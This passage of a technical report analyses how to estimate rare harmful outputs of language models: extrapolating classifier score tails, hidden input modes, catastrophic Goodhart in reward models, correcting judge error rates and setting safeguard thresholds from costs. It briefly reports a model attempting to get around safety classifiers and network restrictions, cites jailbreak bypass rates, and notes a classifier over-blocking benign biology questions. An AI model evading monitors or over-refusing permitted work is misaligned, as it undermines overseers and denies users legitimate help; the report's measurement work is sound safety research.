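The forecasts were too high on average for all four scores, and Detoxify had the largest error by either method. The tails for Detoxify, reply length and harmful tokens seem to be lighter than exponential, meaning that among replies that reach a given score, the share that exceed it by a fixed amount shrinks as that score rises. Raising the evaluation size from 1,000 to 25,000 did not bring the errors for these three scores towards 0.79. Their tails therefore remain lighter than exponential further out, and a moderately larger sample would not have revealed an exponential tail.

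These results and Zhou's both suggest light tails for Detoxify, but they aren't directly comparable. Schwarzer and Niekum used the scale −log(−log s), which is almost identical to the logit when s is near 1 but very different when s is small. The choice of sampling method also changed Detoxify's error by about a third, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

Summing surprise over a whole reply instead of averaging it reversed the direction of the error, making the forecasts 0.66 units too low. Individual forecasts had large errors in both directions.

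In the test on eleven models described earlier, the forecasts were most clearly too low for prompts that WildChat marks as toxic. In one example with 250 evaluation prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum chose that example for its large error, but the typical error over random splits of the same prompts was still 1.5 orders of magnitude.

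So the same conversations produced tails that were too light or too heavy for the line, depending on the score and the selection of prompts. A developer with a new classifier therefore can't assume that an extrapolation will err towards overestimating the risk. The developer can find out only by testing the forecast on held-out data from the same classifier, and that test works only for events common enough to appear in those data.

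### Rare kinds of input that the test never sees

A light or heavy tail at least leaves some trace in the highest scores, but a hidden mode may leave none. Suppose a kind of input makes up a share ε of traffic, the test contains m independent inputs and the deployment contains N. The probability that the kind is absent from the test but present in the deployment is

(1 − ε)^m · [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If ε is 1 in 10,000, a test with 1,000 queries misses the kind 90% of the time. A deployment with 100,000 queries contains about 10 examples on average, and almost always at least one. For the same test and deployment, any kind with a frequency between about 1 in 1,450 and 1 in 144,000 is more likely than not to be missed in the test and then appear in the deployment. A larger deployment extends that range to rarer kinds.

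No curve fitted to test scores can account for a rare kind of input that the test missed, whether or not the curve comes from extreme value theory. Two deployments could be identical except that the second also receives a rare kind of input. In the first, 1 output in a million scores above the threshold. In the second, 1 in 10,000 outputs comes from the rare kind of input and always scores above the threshold, so the total rate is 101 in a million. A test of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of including none from the rare kind, and then the data look the same in both deployments.

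Any method that uses only those scores must therefore usually give the same answer for both deployments, although their true rates differ by a factor of 101. If a method comes within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time in the deployment without the rare kind, it must be wrong by more than a factor of ten at least 85% of the time in the other. This applies to a normal curve, a kernel estimate and a generalized Pareto fit. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same point about replacing their straight line with a generalized Pareto distribution, which can describe a heavier tail but contains no information about kinds of input missing from the sample. The bound from counting, 3 in 1,000, holds in both deployments only because it is so loose.

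Defenders of extrapolation can reply that this is a worst case, and that the scores of rare kinds of input usually overlap with those of common kinds. If the rare inputs are just somewhat riskier versions of ordinary ones, the ordinary tail may well predict them. Jones and colleagues' successes on machine-written queries about a single topic are consistent with this. The assumption is reasonable for paraphrases of one request, but much less so for a jailbreak technique that nobody had used when the developer collected the test data.

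Extra information about the inputs can improve estimates that a better curve can't. A developer who knows that long conversations or unusual languages are rare can oversample them in the test, fit a curve to each group separately and weight the results by each group's share of traffic. This method only accounts for the kinds of input that somebody thought to look for.

### Training the model to have a predictable tail

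Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned a model to make its forecasts accurate in the password game, which deliberately includes a hidden mode. About 0.3% of the prompts carry suffixes that an algorithm optimised to extract the password. Most evaluations of 44 prompts therefore contain none of these suffixes, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one.

A simpler alternative to fine-tuning left the model unchanged and corrected its forecasts with a linear adjustment learned from other passwords. This reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6, compared with about 60 for fine-tuning. The adjustment could correct only errors that were predictable from the original forecast, which barely depended on the missing prompts.

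The large improvement came from squeezing the top scores closer together, which shrinks forecast errors even if the shape of the tail gets no better. The main version of the training blocks changes that would directly raise a risk score, and it squeezed the scores as it lowered the highest probability of revealing the password by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a later version of the game, this training cut the squared error by a factor of 185. After Schwarzer and Niekum adjusted for the squeezing, the factor was 0.20, so the forecast was worse than before training.

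The gentler version limits how far the scores can move and how much their spread can change. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. After the same adjustment, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2, so most of the gain came from a straighter tail. Earlier runs of the main version on the WildChat prompts had ruined the model's replies, but models from the gentler version still answered ordinary questions normally.

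A more predictable model isn't necessarily safer. One run did not block risk scores from rising and kept the same division into evaluation and deployment prompts throughout. The squared forecast error on new passwords fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

The method also doesn't solve the problem of unknown kinds of input, because it works on a hidden mode only if the training data contain examples of that mode. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only new passwords and prompts of the kinds they had trained on. A developer who already has examples of a hidden mode could include them in the evaluation.

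### Data that could settle the question

A company that runs a large chatbot could resolve much of this disagreement with scores it may already store. It would need the unrounded logits for about 100 million outputs but no labels, because the test only measures how often scores exceed a threshold. The company could fit each tail model to random samples of 100,000 outputs, use each fit to estimate the threshold that 1 in a million outputs should exceed, and count how many of the remaining outputs exceed it. If a threshold is right, about 100 should, which is enough to measure the true rate to within about 10% if the outputs are independent.

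Repeating the test with larger samples would help identify the cause of any failure. Random noise should shrink steadily as the sample grows. An error from the shape of the tail should persist or change slowly, as it did for Detoxify on WildChat. A hidden mode that produces 1 in 500,000 outputs would affect few fits until the samples contained several hundred thousand outputs, and then the estimates would jump. Fitting the tail to one month's traffic and testing it on the next month's would show whether new kinds of input arrive faster than the fits can account for them.

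The result would have to cover several classifiers, because Detoxify's logits and the surprise scores behaved very differently on the same texts. It would also apply only to flags in general and to false alarms, which make up most flags. Testing whether the *lower* tail of harmful scores is regular would take thousands of labelled harmful outputs. For example, checking a forecast miss rate of 1 in 1,000 against even ten actual misses would take about 10,000.

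## Whether an extreme score means a harmful output

A tail model could pass every test in the previous section and still predict only how often outputs score above a threshold, whereas developers want to know how often outputs are harmful. Research on rare harms often treats these two rates as the same. Angell and colleagues, for instance, use a judge model to decide which outputs are harmful, so strictly speaking they estimate the probability that the judge labels an output harmful.

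The difference between an extreme score and a harmful output hardly matters when harmful outputs are much more common than false alarms. When they are rarer than false alarms, most flagged outputs are benign, and even the highest scores may be mostly errors. Benign outputs are so numerous that the tiny share with wrongly high scores can outnumber all the harmful outputs. Raising the threshold helps only if these benign outputs run out before the harmful ones do, which depends on the tail of the classifier's errors.

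### What an extreme score implies under different errors

Suppose the logit is a signal (9 for harmful outputs, 0 for benign ones) plus a random error with the same distribution in both classes. The table shows the chance that an output is harmful at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, for three error distributions with equal variance. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, and Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has power-law tails.

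| Logit | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 9 | 99.98% | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| 12 | over 99.99% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 18 | over 99.99% | 7.5% | 0.02% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 7.5% | 0.004% |

With normal errors, each extra logit makes a large error less plausible by a growing factor, so harm soon becomes the better explanation for a high score. With Laplace errors, that factor is constant, and the likelihood ratio levels off at e⁹, or about 8,100, which is too low to overcome the base rate. With Student's t errors, a logit of 30 requires a rare, large error in either class, so it matters little that harmful outputs typically score 9 logits higher. The chance of harm then falls back towards the base rate.

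Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proved that this pattern holds for any bounded measure of quality if the errors are independent of it. The outcome depends on whether the log of the error density falls ever faster, at a constant rate or ever more slowly. The tail index doesn't distinguish these cases, because normal and logistic distributions both have an index of 0, even though logistic errors produce the same levelling off as Laplace errors. The light tails that Zhou found in toxicity logits are therefore compatible with top scores being either nearly always right or usually wrong.

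Errors may also depend on the class. If they vary more among benign outputs than harmful ones, the highest scores can indicate that an output is harmless, even when the errors are normally distributed, as the earlier example with unequal variances showed. Gui and colleagues simulated the equivalent problem for answer quality. One of the failing cases still had a ranking accuracy of 83%, so good ranking on average doesn't guarantee that the highest scores are reliable.

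### Evidence from reward models

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in reward models, because training and selection both push outputs towards the highest scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score U as the true value V plus an error X. They prove two results about outputs that score above a rising threshold t:

- If X is independent of V and has a heavy enough tail, and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average of V among the selected outputs returns to its overall average.
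- If X is independent of V and its tail falls faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also show that a common training safeguard, penalizing the model for drifting from the original, doesn't prevent the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar contrast between normal and heavier-tailed errors.

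Their measurements were more reassuring. One reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, although its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous. This evidence is indirect because they measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors. They also acknowledge that real errors probably depend on the true value.

The opposing argument is that a well-trained classifier ranks texts most accurately at the top of its score range. Clear examples of harm contain many signs of it, whereas most benign texts that cause false alarms contain only a few and should get middling scores. Gui and colleagues' tests of 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt, mostly support this. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the four highest-scoring responses were correct more often than average. All six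 exceptions involved writing code. One of the six involved Starling-7B, apparently the same model that Kwa and colleagues had found to be light-tailed.

However, these tests are easier than finding rare harms. The top four of 32 responses are the top 12.5%, a much larger share than 1 in 100,000, and beating the average shows little when harm is rare. If 1 in 100,000 ordinary outputs and 1 in 1,000 top-scoring outputs were harmful, harm would be 100 times as common among the top scores, but 99.9% of those outputs would still be benign. A classifier can therefore rank outputs very well at the top and still be wrong about most of them.

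The shape of the scores alone isn't enough to tell which classifiers fail. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses that shape to decide how far to trust the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and reports better results than fixed rules. In that paper, a heavy tail means many responses near the maximum score, not a power law. But when Gui and colleagues tried to predict where considering fewer responses would help, the spread of the top scores did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.36. Two measures that use labels, ranking accuracy and the correctness of the top responses, had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.98. Gui and colleagues lacked the data to test Best-of-Tails itself.

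Errors in a harm classifier's highest scores matter more when outputs are chosen from a larger pool. A flaw confined to the top 1 in 10,000 scores hardly affects a choice among ten outputs, but can dominate a choice among 10,000. A red team that generates a million outputs and keeps the ten with the highest scores could find that all ten are classifier errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) argues that choosing the best of n outputs avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart, because under its assumptions the expected reward can grow no faster than a power of log n. But a limit on the reward doesn't show that the chosen outputs are as harmful as their scores suggest.

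A developer can check a deployed classifier directly with little labelling. Reviewers label the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs out of, say, 10 million, and compare the share of harmful ones in the top 100 with the share in the next 900. If the share rises towards the top, a higher threshold will make flags more reliable. If it levels off at a low value, a higher threshold will mainly cause the classifier to miss more harmful outputs.

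### Correcting the flag rate

A developer who only wants to know the base rate might not need reliable individual flags. If D is the detection rate (the share of harmful outputs flagged) and F is the false-alarm rate, then

flag rate = D · π + F · (1 − π)

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (flag rate − F) / (D − F).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form for language models that judge other models' outputs.

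The correction works well when harm is common but breaks down when it is rare. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the flag rate is 0.1009%. Suppose the developer knows the false-alarm rate only to within a tenth of its value:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated harmful outputs per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 12.1 |
| 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 0.11% | −10.1 |

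The error is about eleven times the base rate. A mistake about the detection rate matters much less, because assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only from 1.0 to 1.13. It would take about 12 million labelled benign outputs to make the standard error due to the false-alarm rate as small as the base rate, and about 1.2 billion to make it a tenth of the base rate.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test whether a failure rate is below a target. The test adjusts the target for the judge's errors, to F + (D − F) · target. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the test must distinguish a flag rate of 0.1009% from the 0.1000% that the classifier would produce if no outputs were harmful.

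Negative estimates are meaningless, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, and a common response is to replace them with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this whenever the flag rate is below its judge's false-alarm rate of 3.2%, an estimate based on 3 errors in 94 cases. For rare harms, this biases the estimates upward. If the standard error of the false-alarm rate is a tenth of its value, as in the example, estimates from repeated calibrations would average about five times the true base rate, because negative estimates no longer offset the high ones.

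### What recent work on judges implies for rare harm

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for language-model judges and provide confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in both error rates. The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² · F(1 − F)/m₀ + π² · D(1 − D)/m₁] / (D − F)²

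where p is the flag rate among n outputs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled benign and harmful outputs. When π is tiny, the term with m₁ almost vanishes, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from false alarms.

By their formula, with the error rates in the example, a judge is better than the same human labels alone only when the base rate is above roughly 0.14%. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, counting harmful outputs among 10 million random human labels would give a relative error of about 10%. Using those labels to calibrate the judge would raise the error to about 110%, even with unlimited judged outputs. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers, beat human labels alone.

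Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, proposes checking D − F, known as Youden's J, before trusting a correction, because the variance grows as 1/J². This check is sensible for weak judges, but it misses the problem here. J in the example is an excellent 0.899, but the numerator of the correction is the difference between two nearly equal rates.

Fiedler's other warning, which matters more for rare harms, is against calibrating a judge on one model and reusing the error rates for another, as developers often do. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, a comparison with shared calibration confidently ranked two models in the wrong order. For rare harms, a tiny difference in error rates would be enough to cause this mistake. If a new model writes slightly more crime fiction and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, a correction using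 the old rate adds 11 harmful outputs per 100,000 to the new model's estimate. The new model could then appear several times more dangerous than the old one when it is safer.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest handles judge errors in daily measurements. They note that when 0.1% of content violates a policy and the judge's false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. They therefore tune the judge to reduce false alarms and treat sudden rises as suspect until experts have reviewed the most influential cases. As a rule of thumb, they correct for judge errors once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. For harm at 1 in 100,000, a false-alarm rate of 1 in a million would meet that threshold.

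Experts usually find that false alarms at Pinterest are close to the policy's limit, and rarely harmless content. This partly supports trusting high scores, because a wrong flag can still be informative. But it also means that a small change in the definition of harm can change the measured rate considerably.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking. These figures describe users' messages rather than harmful outputs, but the measurement problem is the same. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease, and says that small differences in method can significantly change such figures and that its estimates may change materially.

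The post gives no error rates for the detector. If OpenAI knew the false-alarm rate only to within 0.01 percentage points, the true share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania could be from roughly zero to 0.02%. Clinicians who judged whether the model's *responses* were desirable agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so human labels don't remove the uncertainty either. OpenAI tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations, but says that error rates on these don't represent those in ordinary traffic.

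### Harmful outputs in the benign sample

Label errors can distort the measured false-alarm rate before any correction begins. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a million unlabelled outputs treated as benign will include about ten harmful ones. Suppose the developer chooses a threshold that 1 in 100,000 benign outputs exceed. About ten benign outputs will score above it, and if all ten harmful ones do too, the measured false-alarm rate will be 2 in 100,000, twice the true rate.

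The relative error is about π · D/F, so it grows as the threshold rises. When the detection rate D is near 100%, contamination adds only 1% to a false-alarm rate F of 0.1%, but it makes a rate of 1 in a million look eleven times as high as it is. If the developer then raises the threshold until only ten outputs score above it, and the harmful outputs are evenly spread among the top 20, five of them will fall below the new threshold and be missed.

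Extreme value fits are especially vulnerable to contamination by harmful outputs. Analysts normally raise the cut-off to exclude ordinary scores, which makes harmful outputs a larger share of the scores that remain. If ten harmful outputs are among the top 100 scores, they make up 10% of that group but only 0.1% of the top 10,000. As when setting a threshold by counting, the remedy is for reviewers to label the highest-scoring outputs and remove the harmful ones.

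The harmful sample can also include benign outputs by mistake. If 10 of 1,000 supposedly harmful outputs are benign and score low, the measured miss rate will be at least 1%, however good the classifier is. Reviewers should recheck the apparent misses before anyone models the lower tail.

### Labelling more outputs at high scores

A better use of human labels is the reweighted sampling of logged traffic described earlier. In its simplest form, stratified sampling, the developer divides the outputs into groups by score, labels a random sample from each group and estimates the total as

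harmful outputs = Σ Nₖ · (hₖ/nₖ)

where group k contains Nₖ outputs, of which reviewers label nₖ and find hₖ harmful. The classifier decides only where to look. If its scores are poor, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased, provided that every group has some labels and the labels are correct.

Pinterest uses a continuous version, in which the chance of selection is proportional to the number of views times the risk score plus a small constant. The constant keeps items with very low scores in the sample. Dobi and colleagues report that adding the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times more common among the labelled items. In their simulation, with violations at 0.5%, it also made the confidence interval 46% narrower. But raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the plain score, because a few violations with low scores then received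 very large weights.

The worked example of 10 million outputs shows what stratified labelling can achieve for rarer harms. Suppose that 8 of the 10 missed harmful outputs score just below the threshold and the other 2 score much lower:

| Score group | Outputs | Harmful | Labels | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,090 | 90 | 10,090 | 1 |
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 10 |
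| All lower scores | 9,889,910 | 2 | 10,000 | 989 |

Labelling every flagged output gives the exact number of harmful outputs caught, even if the false-alarm rate is unknown. This takes about 10,000 labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction would need 12 million for even a rough estimate of the base rate.

Reviewers can't estimate the miss rate from the flagged outputs alone. If they find 90 harmful outputs, the classifier may have missed 10 or 910, which would make its detection rate 90% or 9%. To find out which, they have to label some outputs below the threshold. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. It concludes that a flag rate near zero provides no information about the true failure rate. This is slightly too strong, because if a judge catches 20% of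 failures and flags none of 10,000 outputs, the failure rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. But the developer can learn the 20% figure only by labelling outputs that the judge didn't flag.

Even with 10,000 labels, reviewers would almost certainly find nothing harmful in the lowest group, and the usual estimate of the total would be close to the correct 100. But by the rule of three, that group could still contain up to about 3,000 harmful outputs, so the guaranteed detection rate is only about 3%. Reducing that bound to 10 harmful outputs would take nearly 3 million labels.

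Human mistakes have the greatest effect in the same group. If reviewers wrongly label 1 in 10,000 benign outputs harmful, there is a 63% chance of at least one mistake among the 10,000 labels. Each mistake adds 989 to the estimate, about ten times the true total. Reviewing every output labelled harmful in that group a second time would catch most of these mistakes with little extra work, but it would not find harmful outputs that were never sampled.

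## Setting the threshold from the costs of misses and false alarms

A developer who knows how many outputs are harmful still has to decide which ones to flag. The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A false alarm annoys a user or wastes a reviewer's time, while a miss may do lasting damage.

### The cost-minimising rule

Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, c_FA the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the output has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FA, and letting it through has an expected cost of p · c_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

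p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this two-class rule, applied here with the cost of correct decisions set to zero. If a miss is 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should flag any output with more than about a 0.01% chance of harm. Most flags will then be wrong, so low precision doesn't by itself show that a threshold is too low.

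Combining the rule with Bayes' rule gives a condition on the likelihood ratio, where R is the cost ratio c_miss/c_FA:

f₁(s)/f₀(s) > (1/R) · (1 − π)/π

For rare harms, the right-hand side is almost exactly 1/(R · π), so only the product of the cost ratio and the base rate matters. Overestimating either one tenfold moves the threshold by the same amount. A single threshold on the score can implement the rule only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score, which is not true for some pairs of fitted curves.

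In Elkan's general version, the costs of a miss and a false alarm are both differences. The cost of a miss, for example, is the cost of letting a harmful output through minus the cost of flagging it. If a user would have found the same information elsewhere within minutes, flagging the output prevents little harm, so the cost of a miss is small however alarming the text looks. Elkan advises measuring everything from one baseline, the situation before the decision, because people who think in terms of costs easily write down contradictory figures.

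The classifier's own score can serve as p only after a correction for the deployment base rate, which Elkan provides. If p is right at base rate b, the probability at a new base rate b′ is

p′ = b′ · (p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′).

Suppose half the training data was harmful and a new output scores 0.99. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the output has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That is high enough to flag it if the cost ratio is 10,000, but not if the ratio is 100, which requires a chance of about 1%. The thresholds on the original score would be 0.91 for a ratio of 10,000 and 0.999 for a ratio of 100.

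The correction assumes that harmful and benign outputs in deployment each resemble those in training, which is doubtful for classifiers trained on synthetic text. Elkan also notes that some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For these, one can find the matching threshold empirically. One can also build the costs into training by changing the number of benign examples, but Elkan argues that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods and recommends setting the threshold after training.

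### How the cost ratio moves the threshold

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and harmful scores one with mean 4, both with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale without limits. The log of the likelihood ratio at score z is then 4z − 8, so the threshold for a required ratio L is 2 + log(L)/4. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the rule gives:

| Cost ratio | Required likelihood ratio | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
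|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.42 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.58 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.73 | 0.01% | 39% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 4.88 | 0.00005% | 81% |

Among 10 million outputs, 100 of them harmful, the best threshold gives about 50,000 false alarms and 8 misses if a miss is 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as costly, it gives about 970 false alarms and 39 misses. If the two errors are equally costly, the best threshold catches only 19 of the harmful outputs, and the classifier reduces the total cost by 14% compared with flagging nothing.

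The cost ratio also determines which tail the developer needs to know. Suppose a test set has 10,000 benign and 50 harmful outputs. At a cost ratio of 10,000, about 50 benign scores lie above the threshold, so counting them gives the false-alarm rate to within about 14%. But only about four harmful scores lie below the threshold, and at a cost ratio of a million there would usually be none. A high cost ratio therefore puts the threshold among the bulk of the benign scores and makes the lower tail of the harmful scores the hard one to estimate.

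Costly false alarms raise the threshold, which makes the false-alarm rate hard to measure because few benign scores lie above it. At a cost ratio of 100, only one benign score in 10,000 does, and at a cost ratio of 1 the test set would have to be about 200 times larger to contain one such score on average. The miss rate is easy to measure, because 20 to 40 of the 50 harmful scores fall below the threshold.

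If a miss is not much worse than a false alarm, the data may not justify flagging any outputs. The forensic rule for capping likelihood ratios allows a ratio of at most about 9,800 for a sample of 10,000 benign and 50 harmful outputs. If 1 in 100,000 outputs is harmful, a developer who respects that cap and considers a miss less than ten times as bad as a false alarm should flag nothing.

Some misbehaviour is more common than that. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Claude Opus 5 inside the company caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a cost ratio of 100, the threshold in the example falls from 3.73 to 3.15, which lowers the miss rate from 39% to 20% and raises the false-alarm rate to 0.08%.

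### Budgets in place of stated costs

Few developers publish a cost ratio. Most choose a false-alarm budget, such as 0.1% of benign traffic, and catch as many harmful outputs as they can within it. This is reasonable because nobody can say with confidence how many wrongly refused chemistry questions equal one answer that helps somebody build a weapon. The base rate of harmful outputs is also uncertain, and attackers can change it overnight. A false-alarm budget requires neither the cost ratio nor the base rate, and a developer can certify it by counting benign outputs. It can also be matched to practical limits, such as how many flags reviewers can read in a day.

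The two approaches rank outputs in the same way. Among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, flagging the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most harm, so a budget differs from the cost rule only in where it puts the cut. That means every budget implies a cost ratio, whether or not anyone has thought about it. In the example:

| False-alarm budget | Miss rate | Implied cost ratio, base rate 1 in 100,000 | Implied cost ratio, base rate 1 in a million |
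|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 27,000 | 270,000 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 0.001% | 60% | 12 | 120 |

A developer who adopts the strictest budget treats a miss as no worse than 12 false alarms, which would be hard to defend for a serious harm. The last two columns also show that when harm becomes ten times rarer, a fixed budget implies that each miss is ten times as bad, even though the harm itself is the same.

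Improvements to the classifier have a similar effect. Suppose a better classifier raises the mean of the harmful scores from 4 to 5. Under a budget of 0.1%, the miss rate falls from 18% to 3% and the false alarm rate stays the same. Under the cost rule, with the old budget's implied ratio of 1,300, the miss rate falls to 5% and false alarms fall by almost two thirds. Either outcome may be reasonable, but keeping the budget fixed leads to the first without anyone having decided that it is better.

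One argument against budgets is that a rough cost ratio is often good enough. If the true ratio in the example is 10,000 and the developer uses 5,000 or 20,000, the total cost is about 7% higher than the minimum. A tenfold error in the ratio raises the total cost by 60% to 100%, and a hundredfold error multiplies it by three to six. So the cost rule works well for harms such as spam or insults, where sensible people might disagree about the ratio by a factor of two or three. For catastrophic harms they may disagree by a factor of a thousand, so a budget is a reasonable place to start.

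The developer can check what trade-off a budget implies without fitting a curve. To do this, they lower the threshold slightly and have reviewers label the newly flagged outputs. If reviewers find one harmful output for every 1,300 benign ones, keeping the old threshold means accepting one miss to avoid 1,300 false alarms. The people responsible for the product can then decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

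### Thresholds and error rates of deployed safeguards

Anthropic has mostly used false-alarm budgets. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's first such system. An early prototype that put robustness first refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For a later version aimed at chemical weapons, the team chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within three limits on false alarms: 0.5% extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations, 5% on single-turn WildChat conversations, and 5% extra on OR-Bench, a second test set for unnecessary refusals.

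Kramár and colleagues at Google chose the threshold for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. They gave a weight of 2 to false alarms on benign security questions that resemble attacks, but the data for setting the threshold contained no such questions, so this weight affected only the test scores.

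These weights apply to the *rates* of false alarms and misses, so the tenfold weight on false alarms does not make each one ten times worse than a miss. Benign prompts vastly outnumber attacks, and the implied cost of a miss relative to a false alarm is (5/50) · (1 − π)/π, where π is the fraction of prompts that are attacks. If 1 prompt in 100,000 is an attack, a miss counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms, and if 1 in 1,000 is, it counts as much as about 100. In both cases the rule flags a prompt when its likelihood ratio exceeds 10.

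Kramár and colleagues had originally given missed attacks a weight of 1, and changed it to 5 because the probes missed too many. They also tried hard limits on the false-alarm rate, but found the results confusing because they changed abruptly. The table sets the published figures for the two companies' systems side by side, using the Google team's selected probe:

| Safeguard | Basis for the threshold | False alarms or flags | Detection |
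|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, later version | Limits on three benign sets | 0.38 points more refusals in traffic | Over 95% of held-out attacks refused |
| Cunningham and colleagues, final system | Budget of 0.1% on WildChat | 0.05% of traffic | One serious bypass in about 198,000 attempts |
| Kramár and colleagues, weights 50 and 5 | Weighted error rates | 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts | 91% of short attack prompts |
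| Kramár and colleagues, weights 50 and 1 | Weighted error rates | 0.2% of ordinary coding prompts | 83% of short attack prompts |

Of the two versions of the Google probe, the one with the lighter weight on misses had a false alarm rate about 0.5 percentage points lower and a miss rate about 8 points higher. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the lighter weight is the better choice only if a miss is less than about 6,000 times as bad as a false alarm. On attack prompts that another model had rewritten to look innocent, the miss rate was much higher under both settings, at 42% and 70%.

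Comparing the rows is less informative because each team measured something different. The 95% in the first row includes attacks that the language model would have refused anyway, and it refused 14% without classifiers. The 0.38-point increase comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals.

Much of the drop in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% between Anthropic's two systems may come from the threshold rather than a better design. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and calibrated it to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The evidence on detection is also limited. Red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt system and one in 198,000 on the final system. At the rebuilt system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or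 none by chance about 12% of the time.

Newer systems still differ widely in how often they flag benign requests. *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports Anthropic's claim that the model's classifiers trigger 85% less often than before, and a fall from 42% to 5% on the FrontierBench benchmark. Nerdschalk's *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate* reports a 98.7% detection rate for those models on prompts related to biological risk. Readers can infer little about the cost ratio from a detection rate without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

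An average false-alarm rate can also hide which users the false alarms affect. In a small test by seconds0, the classifier guarding Claude Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 benign academic questions. It blocked every high-school biology question and 73% of virology questions, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Anthropic may have adjusted the classifier since. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions. A limit on false alarms across general traffic allows this because biology students make up a small part of that traffic.

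### Costs that vary from case to case

One cost ratio for all outputs is a simplification. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. The bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds

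(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x),

which is 40% for a payment of $10 and 3.8% for one of $1,000. It can therefore be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

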